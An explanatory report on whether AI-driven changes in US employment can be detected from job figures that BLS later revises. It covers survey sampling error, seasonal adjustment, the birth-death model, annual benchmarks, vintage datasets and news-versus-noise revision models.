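# Detecting an AI-driven labor market break when official statistics are later revised

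## What would count as an AI-driven break, and why first figures may miss it

The US government publishes a count of jobs about three weeks after the period it describes, and revises it for a year or more. Central bankers, investors and employers act on the early number, which is also some of the first official evidence on whether artificial intelligence is changing the labor market. Detecting an AI-driven break means recognising, from figures that will later be revised, that AI has caused a lasting change in the pattern of employment.

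The jobs report of 4 December 2026 is a fair example of how first figures get revised. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000, as Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*. The unemployment rate fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which compiles the figures, also lowered its estimates for the two previous months by a total of 78,000 jobs. It cut September's gain from 60,000 to 3,000 and October's from 165,000 to 144,000. It had already raised September's figure from 29,000 to 60,000 in the October edition of *The Employment Situation* (BLS, 2026), so the estimate for that month rose and then fell within about nine weeks.

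Economists looking at the same numbers that Friday reached very different conclusions, which Rainey (2026) collected in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that most people who want work already have it and employers are running out of people to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak". Andrew Husby of BNP Paribas saw an economy settling into a "new normal" of slow job growth, with productivity making up the difference, which would be a break if he is right.

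A careful reader could have inferred very little that day from November's figures alone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts a 90 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 122,000 around each monthly change in jobs, which covers only sampling error. The true change for November therefore plausibly lay anywhere between a loss of 128,000 and a gain of 116,000, a range that includes the forecasters' 90,000. The dip in unemployment was smaller than the survey can reliably detect. It was also odd because the labor force shrank by 178,000 while only 22,000 more people reported having a job, as Hamrick (2026) noted in *The Brief, Briefly*.

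Averaging over several months helps somewhat. Job gains averaged 47,000 a month from September to November, against 67,000 over the twelve months before November, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026). This slowdown is small next to the error in the data. In *Six Takeaways from the November Jobs Report*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) argued that zero is not a special threshold. He put the underlying trend at perhaps 30,000 to 60,000 jobs a month, so a reading just below zero, though it made headlines, falls short of the trend by an ordinary amount.

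### Where the numbers come from

Jobs and unemployment can fall in the same month partly because the two figures come from separate surveys.

The job count comes from the payroll survey (Current Employment Statistics). Each month BLS asks about 119,000 businesses and government agencies how many people were on their payrolls in the pay period that includes the 12th. Their worksites hold roughly 26 percent of all nonfarm payroll jobs. The survey counts jobs, so a person with two employers appears twice. It leaves out farm workers and self-employed people whose businesses are unincorporated.

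The unemployment rate comes from the household survey (the Current Population Survey), for which the Census Bureau contacts about 60,000 households. The survey classifies people as employed, unemployed or outside the labor force. It also records their age, education and occupation, which the payroll survey does not. But it is less precise. By official estimates, a monthly change in employment has to reach about 650,000 to be statistically significant. The series will also permanently lack data for October 2025, because a government shutdown stopped collection.

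Neither survey is a full count. The closest is the tax-record count (the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages), which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) builds mainly from employers' unemployment insurance filings. It covers more than 95 percent of US jobs, according to BLS, but it is slow. BLS published the figures for the first quarter of 2026 on 28 August and scheduled those for the second quarter for 2 December, according to its *County Employment and Wages* (2026). So when the November report came out, the tax-record count reached only to June. At the same lag, the count that includes November 2026 will arrive around the end of May 2027.

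The *first release* is the first official figure for a given month, such as the 29,000 for September. A *revision* is the difference between a later published figure and an earlier one for the same month. BLS revises each payroll figure in the two following months, as late replies come in and it recalculates the seasonal adjustment. Once a year it also adjusts the series to match the March count from tax records, a correction that has changed total employment by an average of 0.2 percent over the past ten years. A *vintage* is the whole series as it stood on one publication date. September's gain is 60,000 in the 6 November vintage and 3,000 in the 4 December vintage. *Comparing with the original*, an article in the agency's *Monthly Labor Review*, arranges the vintages in a triangle, with one row for each publication date. Each row shows the figures an observer could have seen on that date.

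A first release can miss a change because some businesses reply late and, less obviously, because new firms take time to enter the sample and BLS fills the gap with estimates. BLS assumes that businesses that have closed followed the same trend as those still reporting. It then adds a forecast of the remaining effect of openings and closures, fitted to the past five years and adjusted with current sample information. This method works well while the near future resembles the recent past, but when a break occurs, part of the first figure leans towards the old pattern.

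### What a structural break is

A *structural break* is a lasting change in how a series behaves. For monthly job growth the simplest version fits on two lines. Let *y*ₜ be the change in jobs in month *t*:

*y*ₜ = μ + εₜ before month τ

*y*ₜ = μ + δ + εₜ from month τ onwards

Here μ is the old average gain, εₜ is the ordinary variation from month to month, τ is the date of the break and δ is its size. The observer has to estimate all four from the published values of *y*. Even a modest δ matters if it lasts. If δ is minus 50,000, employment is 600,000 below its old path after a year and 1.2 million below after two. Yet 50,000 is well under half the margin of error on a single month's figure.

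A one-month shock looks much more dramatic than a break but means less. It is a large εₜ, after which growth returns to μ. For example, payrolls fell by 156,000 in February 2026 and rose by 214,000 in March, according to the current BLS figures reproduced in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). Some shocks permanently change the number of jobs without changing the growth rate. In October 2025, government employment fell by 153,000 while private employers added 13,000. Even if none of those government jobs comes back, the loss is a single step down, and growth can continue at the same rate as before.

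Recessions are harder to tell apart from breaks. A recession is a broad fall in economic activity that lasts for months, and job growth normally recovers afterwards. Until it ends, though, it produces the same run of low values as a negative δ. Output can help distinguish the two, since it falls in a recession but could keep growing if AI were replacing labor and hiring stalled. This test is imperfect because a recession and a break can happen at the same time. Employers may well reorganise work around new software during a recession.

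In slow drift, μ falls a little every year, and there is no date τ. An ageing population causes this, as does a gradual decline in immigration. By Hamrick's figures, employers added about 165,000 jobs a month in 2019, roughly 10,000 in 2025 and 71,000 in 2026 up to November. Job growth has clearly slowed since 2019, but three averages are not enough to tell whether it dropped suddenly, declined gradually, or dipped and has now partly recovered.

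Calling a break *AI-driven* adds the claim that δ would have been absent, or clearly smaller, without AI. The effect of AI includes tasks taken over by software, posts that employers leave empty because they expect AI to do the work next year, and jobs that AI creates. Rainey, for example, attributes November's 13,000 new manufacturing jobs partly to heavy investment in AI. The national total nets these gains against any losses, so AI could be reshaping the labor market considerably while δ for the total stayed near zero.

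### Forms the break could take

Most discussion assumes an AI-driven break would take its simplest form, slower growth in total jobs. The payroll survey would show it first and the tax-record count would confirm it later. But low immigration is currently a strong competing explanation for slow job growth. Brown reports that policymakers have warned that the economy needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment low when few immigrants are arriving. Slow job growth with falling unemployment fits a shortage of workers at least as well as a shortage of demand for them. Wages should help distinguish the two, since scarce workers should be getting larger raises, but the wage evidence is mixed. Pay rose 3.0 percent over the year to November, the slowest in more than five years, while Baker calculates an annual rate of 3.6 percent by comparing the latest three months with the previous three.

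Higher unemployment would be better evidence of falling demand for labor. It would appear in the household survey if displaced workers kept looking for jobs and failed to find them. So far the unemployment rate has fallen, from 4.5 percent in November 2025 to 4.0 percent a year later. But people who give up looking are no longer counted as unemployed, so the rate needs to be read together with participation, the share of adults working or seeking work. Participation fell from 62.5 to 61.8 percent over the same twelve months, which could reflect retirement, lower immigration or discouragement.

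A break could also move work between groups, for instance from younger to older staff or from clerical occupations to care work, without changing either headline number. Of the three sources, only the household survey records occupation and age. The payroll survey and the tax-record count sort jobs by industry, which is a rough substitute. Baker finds AI's impact "still largely invisible" in the industry figures. He thinks a claim of substantial losses is plausible in only one major sector, insurance, which lost 77,200 jobs, or 2.6 percent, over the year.

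Estimates for small groups are noisy. Between September and October 2026, the unemployment rate for people without a high school diploma jumped from 4.3 to 5.8 percent, while the national rate fell by a tenth of a point. That jump is weak evidence of a real change because the sample is small. An analyst who checks enough occupations and age groups will also find one that moved sharply in the expected direction by chance.

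The headline figures are most likely to miss an AI-driven break in which hiring falls without layoffs. The monthly change in jobs equals hires minus departures. Suppose employers hire 5 million people in a month while 4.93 million leave, so payrolls grow by 70,000. If employers then stop filling half a million posts, and workers who see fewer openings make half a million fewer moves, payrolls still grow by 70,000. The drop in hiring hurts people trying to enter employment, such as new graduates. Detecting it requires the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, a separate BLS survey that counts hires, resignations and layoffs. The household survey gives a partial view through its count of unemployed new entrants, which was 778,000 in October 2026. Both Hamrick and Long describe the present market as "low hire, low fire", which is how this kind of break would look, but employers who are merely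 cautious would produce the same pattern.

### Three questions, and the price of a quick answer

Detecting an AI-driven break requires answering three questions: whether the series has changed beyond ordinary variation, whether the change will remain after BLS revises the figures, and whether AI caused it. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next. A statistical test may correctly find a shift in the published numbers that the yearly revision then removes, and a shift that remains after every revision may turn out to come from immigration policy.

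Waiting for more accurate job totals will not establish whether AI caused a change in employment. *Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) notes that monthly figures record what happened but not why. A loss of 57,000 tech jobs in a year, for example, would not by itself show that AI coding tools displaced 57,000 programmers. Identifying the cause requires comparing workers, occupations or firms that differ in how much of their work AI can do.

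Even detecting whether the series has changed involves a trade-off between speed and reliability. Three crude alarms illustrate this. The first sounds whenever a single month's job change is negative, the second when the average of the last three months is negative, and the third when the six-month average is negative. Their results differ widely over the thirteen months from November 2025 to November 2026, using the figures listed by Money Tracker Daily. The right-hand column shows how long each alarm would take to sound if average job growth dropped suddenly from 70,000 to minus 30,000 a month, with no random variation.

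| Alarm sounds when this is below zero | Alarms in the thirteen months | Month of alarm after the drop |
|---|---|---|
| One month's change | 4 (December, February, July, November) | 1st |
| Three-month average | 1 (February) | 3rd |
| Six-month average | 0 | 5th |

The single-month alarm responds immediately but is nearly useless. After its first three warnings, payrolls grew the next month by 160,000, 214,000 and 186,000. The six-month alarm never went off in this period, but it would take nearly half a year to detect even a very large break. If growth fell from 70,000 to 20,000 a month, the economy would add 600,000 fewer jobs a year, yet none of the three alarms would go off except by chance, because average growth would still be above zero. A useful alarm has to measure how far growth is from its old average, so that average has to be known first.

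The table also makes all three alarms look more effective than they would have been at the time, because it uses figures that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had already revised. It shows a loss of 17,000 jobs for December 2025, but BLS first published a gain of 50,000, so the single-month alarm would not have gone off.

BLS faces the same choice when it decides how early to publish. It could revise far less if it waited for every employer's reply, but it publishes early because users want the earliest possible reading and because, it argues in *Revisions to jobs numbers*, the initial estimate is generally very good. It concedes there that some revisions are large enough to change people's view of the economy, such as the revision of November 2012's job gain from 146,000 to 247,000.

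## How US job counts change after they are first published

On 3 July 2025 BLS reported that US employers had added 147,000 jobs in June. It cut the figure to 14,000 in August and to a loss of 13,000 in September. By March 2026 the loss stood at 20,000, according to *The Jobs Report Has a Second Draft*, an online guide to the revisions. June 2025 is an extreme case, but every month's figure goes through the same steps. The table shows each step for June 2025.

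| Date | Step | Change in jobs, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 July 2025 | First release | +147,000 |
| August 2025 | Second estimate: late replies, new seasonal factors | +14,000 |
| 5 September 2025 | Third estimate: the same again | −13,000 |
| 11 February 2026 | Benchmark to March 2025: new starting level, new birth-death forecasts, new seasonal factors | −20,000 (as of 6 March) |
| 28 August 2026 | Preliminary benchmark for March 2026 | No change yet |
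| February 2027 | Final benchmark for March 2026 | Due |
| Each February until 2030 | New seasonal factors | Due |

The last row is there because BLS recalculates five years of seasonal adjustments with every benchmark. The June 2025 figure will therefore keep changing slightly until it is almost five years old.

### The first release and the late replies

In 2025, about 65 percent of participating employers replied in time for the first release, and close to 90 percent in time for the second and third, according to USAFacts' *Ask an Analyst*. *BLS Benchmark Revisions*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary by Pinheiro and Quinlan (2026), puts the first-release rate lower, at just above 55 percent. The rate varies from month to month, which may explain the difference. Over the longer term it has fallen, from a peak of 86.1 percent in October 2014 to 69.5 percent in January 2026,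 according to the series reproduced in CEIC's *United States Current Employment Statistics*.

These rates also leave out businesses that never agreed to take part. *Measuring Payroll Employment* (Decker, 2026), a primer by a Federal Reserve economist, distinguishes the collection rate, which counts only active participants, from the response rate, which counts nearly the whole sample. The response rate is lower and has fallen markedly. Fewer replies increase the sampling error, and they also bias the estimate if the businesses that don't reply are growing faster or slower than those that do.

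BLS estimates June employment by first calculating how fast combined employment grew in each industry at businesses that replied for both May and June. It applies each growth rate to that industry's May estimate, adds a forecast for new and closed businesses, and removes the usual seasonal pattern. Because each month's estimate builds on the one before, an error carries forward until tax records correct it.

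The standard error of the monthly change is 74,335 jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Notes for the CES National Benchmark*. Multiplying by 1.645 gives the 90 percent interval of plus or minus 122,000. That interval does not account for differences between early and late repliers, which were large in June 2025. Before seasonal adjustment, the first estimate for that month was a gain of 517,000 and the third was 326,000, so late replies and corrections lowered the estimate by 191,000 jobs. New seasonal factors offset 31,000 of that decline.

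Estimates for most months change much less. Since 2003, the first and third estimates have differed by an average of 51,000 jobs, ignoring direction, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics table of monthly estimates going back to 1979. But a small early revision is only weak evidence that an estimate is accurate, because the third estimate still comes from the same sample. The estimated gain for March 2024 went from 303,000 to 310,000 over its first two revisions. A year later the benchmark revision cut it to 246,000, and by March 2026 it was 228,000, as *The revision desk* records.

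Recent revisions have mostly been downward. Between the first and third releases, BLS lowered its estimate for every month from January to September 2025, by a total of 548,000 jobs. Bloomberg later counted downward revisions in 16 of the 20 months since the start of 2025, totaling 793,000 jobs, or nearly 40,000 a month. Unusual Whales' *Jobs reports revised down in 16 of 20 months, erasing 793,000 jobs* (2026) relayed that count in October 2026. But BLS later raised its estimate of the January 2026 gain from 130,000 to 160,000, and in November 2026 it raised August's from 133,000 to 186,000.

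A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that users could have predicted part of each revision, which is characteristic of noise rather than news. But the direction has changed before. The average revision was plus 159,000 jobs in 2021, minus 6,000 in 2022, minus 30,000 in 2023 and minus 20,000 in 2024. A user who began adding jobs to the first release because of the 2021 revisions would have been wrong for most of the next four years.

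President Trump responded to the June 2025 revision by firing the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, that August, alleging that the agency's data were "rigged". According to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*, he offered no evidence of manipulation and pointed instead to the size of the revisions. Late replies are enough to explain the largest revision that summer.

### How seasonal adjustment can absorb a break

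Employment swings far more with the seasons than with the economy. Between December 2025 and January 2026, employers shed about 2.65 million jobs, but BLS reported a seasonally adjusted gain of 130,000 because it expected a larger seasonal drop. A 2 percent error in that expected drop would have changed the reported gain by more than 50,000 jobs, as much as a moderate break would.

BLS re-estimates the expected seasonal pattern every month, using all data through the current month. In the payroll survey, it then applies the new seasonal factors to the latest three months. This keeps the factors up to date, but BLS must estimate them with very little evidence of whether a weak autumn reflects a weaker economy or a change in the usual autumn pattern.

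As a simplified example, suppose monthly job growth falls permanently by 60,000 in September, and the program sets each month's seasonal factor by averaging that month's departure from the year's mean over five years. By December, the year's mean has fallen by 20,000. Relative to that mean, September through December are 40,000 lower than normal and the other eight months are 20,000 higher. Averaging over five years divides these differences by five, so the seasonal factors fall by 8,000 for September through December and rise by 4,000 for the other months. After adjustment, the shortfall from September on is 52,000 and a shortfall of 4,000 appears in the months before, so the drop in September is 48,000 instead of 60,000.

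The actual program follows a moving trend and can discount unusual observations, so the share it absorbs will differ. But until the slowdown has lasted through all twelve calendar months, there is still not enough data to fully separate it from a new seasonal pattern. Some of the missing drop reappears later, when BLS recalculates the seasonal factors with more data.

Something like this appears to have happened in 2025. In August, BLS cut its estimate of May's job gain from 144,000 to 19,000. Before seasonal adjustment, the cut was only 28,000. The other 97,000 came from recalculating the seasonal factors after weak June and July figures were added. Employers' replies had shown the May slowdown two months earlier, but the original seasonal adjustment had removed most of it as normal for the season.

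May was unusual for that year. Decker attributes about two-thirds of the revisions to private employment in 2021–2024 to seasonal factors, but less than a tenth of those in 2025. Analysts can guard against this by comparing unadjusted figures with the same month in earlier years, although that comparison is slow to show a change because it spans twelve months of growth.

### The birth-death model

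A new business cannot enter the payroll sample until at least a year after it hires its first employee. A business that has closed seldom answers a questionnaire, so to BLS it looks the same as an open business that is too busy to reply. BLS handles both problems with a two-step estimate.

The first step is to assume that businesses that have stopped replying grew at the same rate as those that still reply. Some of the businesses that stopped replying have closed, and the jobs wrongly counted at them stand in for jobs at new businesses. This works reasonably well because openings and closings tend to rise and fall together.

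New businesses usually create more jobs than this allows for, so in the second step BLS adds a forecast of the remainder. The forecast comes from an ARIMA model, a standard method that extrapolates a series from its own past values and errors. The tax records behind the forecasts for October to December 2026 end in December 2025, about a year earlier.

The forecast is large compared with recent job growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Net Birth-Death Model* lists monthly amounts that add up to 899,000 jobs from April 2025 to March 2026. Over the same twelve months, total employment rose by 211,000 before seasonal adjustment. Without the forecast, the published figures would have shown a loss of almost 700,000 jobs. When growth is this slow, whether the published figures show a gain or a loss can depend on a model. Established employers did not necessarily shrink by almost 700,000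 jobs, however. Decker warns that what remains after subtracting the forecast is the product of a complicated simulation and can mislead when taken literally.

A break that begins among new businesses could go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose that from January 2026 AI tools allowed founders to start companies with far fewer employees, while established employers carried on as before. The sample would show no change, and the forecast, fitted to records from before 2026, would keep adding jobs at the old rate. If the true remainder had fallen by a third, BLS would be overstating growth by about 25,000 jobs a month. Late replies would not correct this, since BLS keeps the same forecast through all three monthly estimates. The benchmark for March 2026 would cover only the first three months of the change, or about 75,000 jobs, which is well within the usual range of error. BLS could also understate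 growth if AI led more people to start businesses that hire.

There is good evidence that the forecast fails at turning points. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) acknowledges in its *CES Birth-Death Model Frequently Asked Questions* that sharp changes in trend can cause large errors. In the year to March 2009, during the recession, the survey overstated employment by 902,000. Decker calculates that forecast errors made up an average of 82 percent of the large benchmark revisions for 2009, 2010 and 2012. BLS responded in 2011 by updating the model with new tax records every quarter instead of once a year.

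BLS has since made a more important change to its birth-death forecast, in two stages. In February 2025 it began to use current information from the sample in the forecast, but only when it recalculated the months from April to October 2024. The method adjusts the forecast for the present month using the past relationship between growth at surveyed businesses and the birth-death remainder. BLS said then that it did not have time to do this in the monthly production schedule. By December 2025 it had found a way, and it announced in *Upcoming Changes to the Establishment Survey Birth-Death Model* (2025) that it would apply the method every month, starting with the January 2026 figures.

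The new method should capture more of an ordinary downturn, in which new and established businesses weaken together. According to Decker, BLS found that the method had improved the forecast for the 2025 benchmark year by more than 200,000 jobs. It would capture less of a break that affects only new businesses, because it relies on the past relationship between new and established businesses.

It also brings a new risk that misleading early sample replies will push the forecast in the same wrong direction, and BLS does not update the forecast when the late replies arrive. Decker raises a similar concern about exaggerated monthly noise. Employ America (2026) saw the clearest early effect in private education and health care, which gained 129,000 jobs in January 2026 and lost 34,000 in February, though a strike by 33,000 Kaiser employees contributed to the loss.

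### The yearly benchmark

Each February, BLS corrects its job counts to match the March count from tax records. It publishes a preliminary estimate of the correction the preceding August or September, without changing the official series. The last three corrections, before seasonal adjustment, were as follows.

| Month corrected | Preliminary | Final |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | −818,000 | −598,000 |
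| March 2025 | −911,000 | −861,000 |
| March 2026 | −79,000 | Due February 2027 |

Other published figures refer to the seasonally adjusted series. In that series, the March 2024 correction was −589,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks* (2025). The March 2025 correction was −898,000, which is the figure Baker (2026) uses in *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers*.

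The preliminary figure of −79,000, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026), may have the wrong sign. In every year from 2019 to 2025, the final correction was higher than the preliminary one, by 94,000 on average. If the final correction for March 2026 is higher by a similar amount, it will be close to zero. That would be encouraging for the new birth-death method, which BLS applied to all twelve months of that year, but one good year is weak evidence. Baker suggests that lower immigration may also have made the revision smaller.

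The March 2025 correction was about half a percent of all jobs. Decker considers the payroll survey highly accurate and points out that yearly revisions to gross domestic product are typically more than twice as large in percentage terms as those to private employment. The survey does measure the number of jobs accurately, but detecting a break requires the growth rate, and half a percent of all jobs can be more than a year's growth. Trading Economics' *US Nonfarm Payrolls Revised Down by 911K* reports that the February 2026 revisions cut job growth for 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, or from 49,000 a month to 15,000. Until then, the published figures showed slow growth in a year that had almost none.

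Economists disagree somewhat on whether the revisions have become worse. Decker finds that the average revision from first to third estimate, as a share of private employment, was more than twice as large in 2020–2025 as in 2015–2019. Pinheiro and Quinlan formally tested for a structural break in the revisions since 1965 and found none. Both findings can be right because they measure different revisions, and those in Decker's baseline period were exceptionally small, averaging about 29,000 jobs a month, compared with 61,000 between 1979 and 2003. A test over six decades would also have difficulty detecting a deterioration that is only a few years old. Pinheiro and Quinlan do find that past benchmark revisions help to predict later ones.

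The source of the error has changed. By Decker's calculation, the birth-death forecast accounted for only 14 percent of the March 2025 correction. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) gives two likelier causes in its preliminary analysis, neither of which better forecasting of new firms would fix: businesses had reported fewer employees in their tax filings than in the survey, and businesses that did not answer the survey had fewer employees on record than those that did.

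The way BLS spreads its correction across the year can give a break the wrong date. The tax records include a count for every month, but BLS uses only the March count and assumes that the error grew at a steady rate since the previous March. April receives one-twelfth of the correction, May two-twelfths, and so on, so each monthly change moves by the same amount. Suppose monthly job growth dropped by 100,000 in October and stayed at that lower level, and the survey missed the drop. By March the survey would be 600,000 too high, and BLS would lower every monthly change since the previous April by 50,000. The corrected series would have the right total for March, but it would show a break half as large that began six months too early. Decker notes that the month-to-month movements from the original survey largely stay in the data for good. The monthly tax records are therefore a better source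 for dating a break.

Those records have faults too. BLS revises the first-quarter count four times. For early 2022, it found errors in the records for services to elderly and disabled people and replaced the count with an estimate about 83,000 jobs higher.

Corrections are proportionally much larger for single industries, where many people look for effects of AI. In the information sector, which includes software publishing and other media and data businesses, the yearly correction averaged about 1.8 percent of employment between 2014 and 2024, ignoring direction. That is roughly ten times the figure for all jobs. In October 2026 a table from the Bureau of Labor Statistics showed that the sector had lost 120,000 jobs over the longest period tested, three times the threshold for statistical significance. But the preliminary benchmark had already indicated that the survey understated the sector's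 employment in March 2026 by 87,000, or 3 percent. Some of the reported decline may therefore be survey error, which the significance test does not account for. The previous year's preliminary benchmark had indicated that the survey overstated employment in the sector by 67,000.

### The household survey

BLS hardly revises the household survey. It calculates new seasonal factors each month but applies them only to the current month, and once a year it revises the previous five years of data. An unemployment rate published in March therefore normally stays unchanged until the following winter.

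Decker points out that the household survey's lack of revisions does not count in its favor. BLS can use tax records to correct the payroll survey, but no such record exists for unemployment, so errors in the household survey stay uncorrected.

The household survey's sampling error is also large. When the unemployment rate is around 6 percent, the 90 percent confidence interval for a monthly change is about 0.3 percentage points either way, or 425,000 unemployed people. Falling response rates affect household surveys as well. According to USAFacts, BLS describes them as a problem across government.

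The survey does have one regular source of sudden jumps. BLS scales the answers up to match the Census Bureau's population estimates, and it brings in new estimates every January. The January 2026 adjustment covered population changes going back to April 2020, but all of it entered the figures in that month because BLS did not revise earlier months (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). A statistical test on the number of employed people would find a step in January 2026 that employers did not cause. The adjustment affects rates less because it changes both the number of unemployed people and the size of the labor force. For levels, it is safer to use the experimental BLS series that spreads the population change over the years in which it occurred.

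Unemployment and participation figures for October 2025 are missing, so the October 2026 report had no year-earlier figures for either. Any method that needs an unbroken monthly series has to estimate the missing values. BLS did recover the October 2025 payroll figures. It first published a loss of 105,000 jobs, then revised the loss to 173,000, and in November 2026 the figure was 140,000.

### Australia's faster tax records

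Tax records can arrive sooner than they do in the United States, where employers file unemployment insurance reports only four times a year. From January 2020 to March 2025, the Australian Bureau of Statistics published weekly payroll statistics based on the tax office's records of wages and withheld tax. Decker cites these statistics as a precedent for using US tax withholding records in the same way.

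Such a series would help most with the errors behind the March 2025 correction. It would cover businesses that ignore the survey and pick up new employers once they began to withhold tax, so statisticians would not need to forecast them from old records. It would still need seasonal adjustment, and if a weekly series had begun in 2020, statisticians would have had only a few years of data, all affected by the pandemic, to estimate normal seasonal patterns.

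## Modelling revisions with vintage data

Testing whether an alarm would have caught a past slowdown requires the job figures as they stood at the time. Economists therefore keep every vintage, or published version, of a series. They can also estimate how far to trust a new figure by studying how the figures for earlier months were revised.

### Vintage datasets

A vintage dataset puts the published versions of a series side by side. In this small example, each column is a vintage with the monthly payroll changes published in one of the three latest jobs reports.

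| Month | 2 October 2026 | 6 November 2026 | 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | +133,000 | +186,000 | +186,000 |
| September | +29,000 | +60,000 | +3,000 |
| October | | +165,000 | +144,000 |
| November | | | −6,000 |

August's first release is missing because BLS published it in September.

Testing a method on the latest data can make it look better than it would have been in real time. Suppose an alarm sounds when average job growth over three months falls below 120,000. In the data available on 6 November, the average for August to October was 137,000, so the alarm would not have sounded. An analyst who tests it on the December vintage gets an average of 111,000 for the same three months and wrongly concludes that it would have sounded on 6 November.

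Researchers can avoid this mistake for US data by using two public archives, the Philadelphia Fed's Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists and the St. Louis Fed's ALFRED (Archival Federal Reserve Economic Data). The San Francisco Fed's *Revisions to Payroll Employment Gains in Historical Context* (2026) uses these archives to track the first revision to each month's job gain back to July 1963.

ALFRED stores each value with the dates between which it was current. The figure of 60,000 for September, for example, was current from 6 November to 3 December. A program can rebuild the vintage for any past date by selecting, for each month, the value that was current on that date. Rebuilding vintages matters more for payrolls than for most series. *Forecasting in the Fog* (Agyekum and Obese, 2026) reports that the average payroll figure since 2000 has been revised 12.9 times, compared with 1.9 times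 for the unemployment rate.

*Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (Ahmed, 2026) warns that the earliest value in ALFRED is not always the first release, because some series entered the archive after several revisions. An analyst has to check this for each series before calling a test real-time.

### News and noise

Vintage data also make it possible to ask whether anyone could have predicted the revisions. For a given month, let *m* be the true change in jobs and *x*ⱼ the *j*-th published estimate. Each estimate is the true value plus an error:

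*x*ⱼ = *m* + *e*ⱼ

If the error is *noise*, it is unrelated to the true value. Sampling error is an example. The published figure then varies more than the truth:

cov(*m*, *e*ⱼ) = 0, so var(*x*ⱼ) = var(*m*) + var(*e*ⱼ)

If the error is *news*, it is unrelated to the published figure. This happens when statisticians have made the best possible use of the information they have and the error consists entirely of what they do not yet know. The published figure then varies less than the truth:

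cov(*x*ⱼ, *e*ⱼ) = 0, so var(*m*) = var(*x*ⱼ) + var(*e*ⱼ)

One quick check is to compare how volatile a series is before and after revision, since volatility falls when revisions remove noise and rises when they add news.

The formal tests go back to work by Gregory Mankiw and Matthew Shapiro in the 1980s, which Swanson and van Dijk (2003), in *Are Statistical Reporting Agencies Getting It Right?*, set out and extended. Let *F* be the fully revised figure, *W* any other information available at first release, and *u* the part of the revision left unexplained. The test for news is a regression of the revision on what was known at the time:

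*F* − *x*₁ = α + β*x*₁ + γ*W* + *u*

If the revision is pure news, α, β and γ are all zero. The test for noise puts the final figure on the right-hand side instead:

*F* − *x*₁ = α + β*F* + *u*

Here α and β are zero if the revision is pure noise. The data can reject both hypotheses, which usually means the revisions contain some of each.

Users can correct only for noise before revisions are published. Suppose the true monthly change has a standard deviation of 200,000 jobs and the first release adds noise with a standard deviation of 75,000. An unusually high first release is probably high partly because of the noise. The regression slope β is −75² / (200² + 75²), or about −0.12, so a user should expect a figure 100,000 above average to be revised down by about 12,000. With pure news, the slope is zero because the revisions depend on reports that have not yet arrived and cannot be predicted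 from the published figures.

Swanson and van Dijk applied the news test to every release of US industrial production and producer prices. Revisions to the unadjusted figures stopped being predictable after three or four months, but revisions to the seasonally adjusted figures remained predictable for at least six to twelve months. They also found that revisions were more volatile in recessions, and that ignoring recessions and structural breaks could lead to the wrong conclusion about whether revisions were predictable. They did not study payrolls, but seasonal adjustment is also a large source of payroll revisions.

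### Combining several releases

Most revisions mix news and noise, so *Modeling data revisions* (Jan Jacobs and Simon van Norden, 2011) presents a model that allows for both. The model treats the true value as never directly observed, even after the last revision. *Modeling Multivariate Data Revisions* (Jacobs, Sarferaz and colleagues, 2013) extends it to several series at once and summarises each release as "'Truth' + 'News' + 'Noise'".

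With two releases, and measuring everything as a departure from its average, a simple version of the model has three equations:

*m*ₜ = ρ*m*ₜ₋₁ + *a*ₜ + *n*₁ₜ + *n*₂ₜ

*x*₁ₜ = *m*ₜ − *n*₁ₜ − *n*₂ₜ + *z*₁ₜ

*x*₂ₜ = *m*ₜ − *n*₂ₜ + *z*₂ₜ

The first equation describes the true change in jobs. It depends partly on the previous month, through ρ, and partly on new developments. Statisticians know about *a* in time for the first release, learn about *n*₁ in time for the second, and still lack *n*₂ after that. The other two equations describe the published figures, each of which omits what statisticians did not yet know and adds noise, *z*. Subtracting one from the other gives the revision:

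*x*₂ₜ − *x*₁ₜ = *n*₁ₜ + *z*₂ₜ − *z*₁ₜ

The *n*₁ part is unpredictable. The *z*₁ part is partly predictable because it is already in the first release.

The full model also allows errors in neighboring months to be related, which is necessary for payroll data because each benchmark correction affects twelve monthly changes at once. rOpenSci distributes a free R package, *reviser*, that fits the model.

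Once the model has been fitted, a *Kalman filter* estimates the true value and updates the estimate whenever a release arrives. It starts from a forecast based on earlier months, then moves part of the way towards the new figure:

new estimate = old estimate + *K* × (release − old estimate)

The fraction *K*, called the gain, is the covariance between the release and the true value divided by the variance of the release, both conditional on everything known before the release. If the release's error is independent noise, *K* equals *P* / (*P* + *N*), where *P* is the variance of the error in the old estimate and *N* is the variance of the noise. If the error is pure news, *K* is 1 and the filter's new estimate equals the release.

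Suppose the forecast for a month is a gain of 70,000 jobs, with a standard error of 80,000. The first release shows a loss of 30,000, with noise of 60,000. Then *K* = 80² / (80² + 60²) = 0.64, and the estimate falls by 64,000 to a gain of 6,000. Its standard error is now 48,000. A month later the second release shows a loss of 10,000, with independent noise of 36,000. *K* is 0.64 again, and the estimate falls to a loss of about 4,000.

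| | Estimate if errors are noise | Estimate if errors are news |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast before any release | +70,000 | +70,000 |
| After first release of −30,000 | +6,000 | −30,000 |
| After second release of −10,000 | −4,000 | −10,000 |

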